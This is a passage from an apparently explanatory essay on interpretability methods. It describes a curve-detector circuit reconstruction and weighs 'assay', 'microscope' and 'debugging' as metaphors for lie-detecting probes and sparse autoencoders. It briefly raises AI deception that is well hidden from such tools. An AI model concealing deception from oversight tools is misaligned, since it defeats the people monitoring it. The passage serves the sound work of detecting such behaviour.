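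3. To rule out that these neurons recognised particular curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves. The response didn't depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in.
4. They traced the connections back to the input and found that simple edge detectors combine into lines, and lines into curves.
5. One of them set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same plan. Its responses closely matched the original's.

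The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, yet the team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Rebuilding the circuit from that description was a demanding test, because a wrong description would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. Full access made every step possible, but the team also had a precise question and several methods they could check against one another. Curve detection is much easier to study than deception, though, because anyone can draw a curve and see whether the detector responds.

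### Assay, microscope or debugging

An *assay* is a laboratory test for one specified thing. A home pregnancy test, for example, detects a hormone and has a control line to show that the test worked. The term suits a probe for lies because it reminds people to ask what the probe detects and how often it is wrong. It also keeps expectations modest, because people know that a negative pregnancy test doesn't rule out other conditions. But the chemistry of an assay is much the same in every patient, while a probe usually needs new training and checks for every model.

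"Microscope", a term both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used, suits exploration better. Cells, organs and whole animals are all worth studying, so a biologist doesn't look for one correct magnification. Williams and colleagues make the same point about networks. When a larger SAE splits one feature into several, the different levels of detail may suit different purposes, though researchers often worry about which version is the true one. However, "microscope" misleadingly suggests a direct view. An SAE shows a reconstruction, and its features depend partly on how researchers trained it.

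Google's *Gemma Scope* page calls the tools a microscope but also says that researchers can use them to "debug" problems such as hallucinations. Programmers debug software by reproducing a known failure, changing one thing and checking whether the failure stops. Interpretability researchers can work in much the same way. Kästner and Crook cite CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and let them predict others like it.

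Debugging is the most accurate of the three descriptions when a model has visibly misbehaved, because it includes intervening and then checking the result. It describes the fix less accurately, since a network has no line of faulty code to correct. It also depends on someone noticing the failure, so a company worried about well-hidden deception may have nothing to debug.
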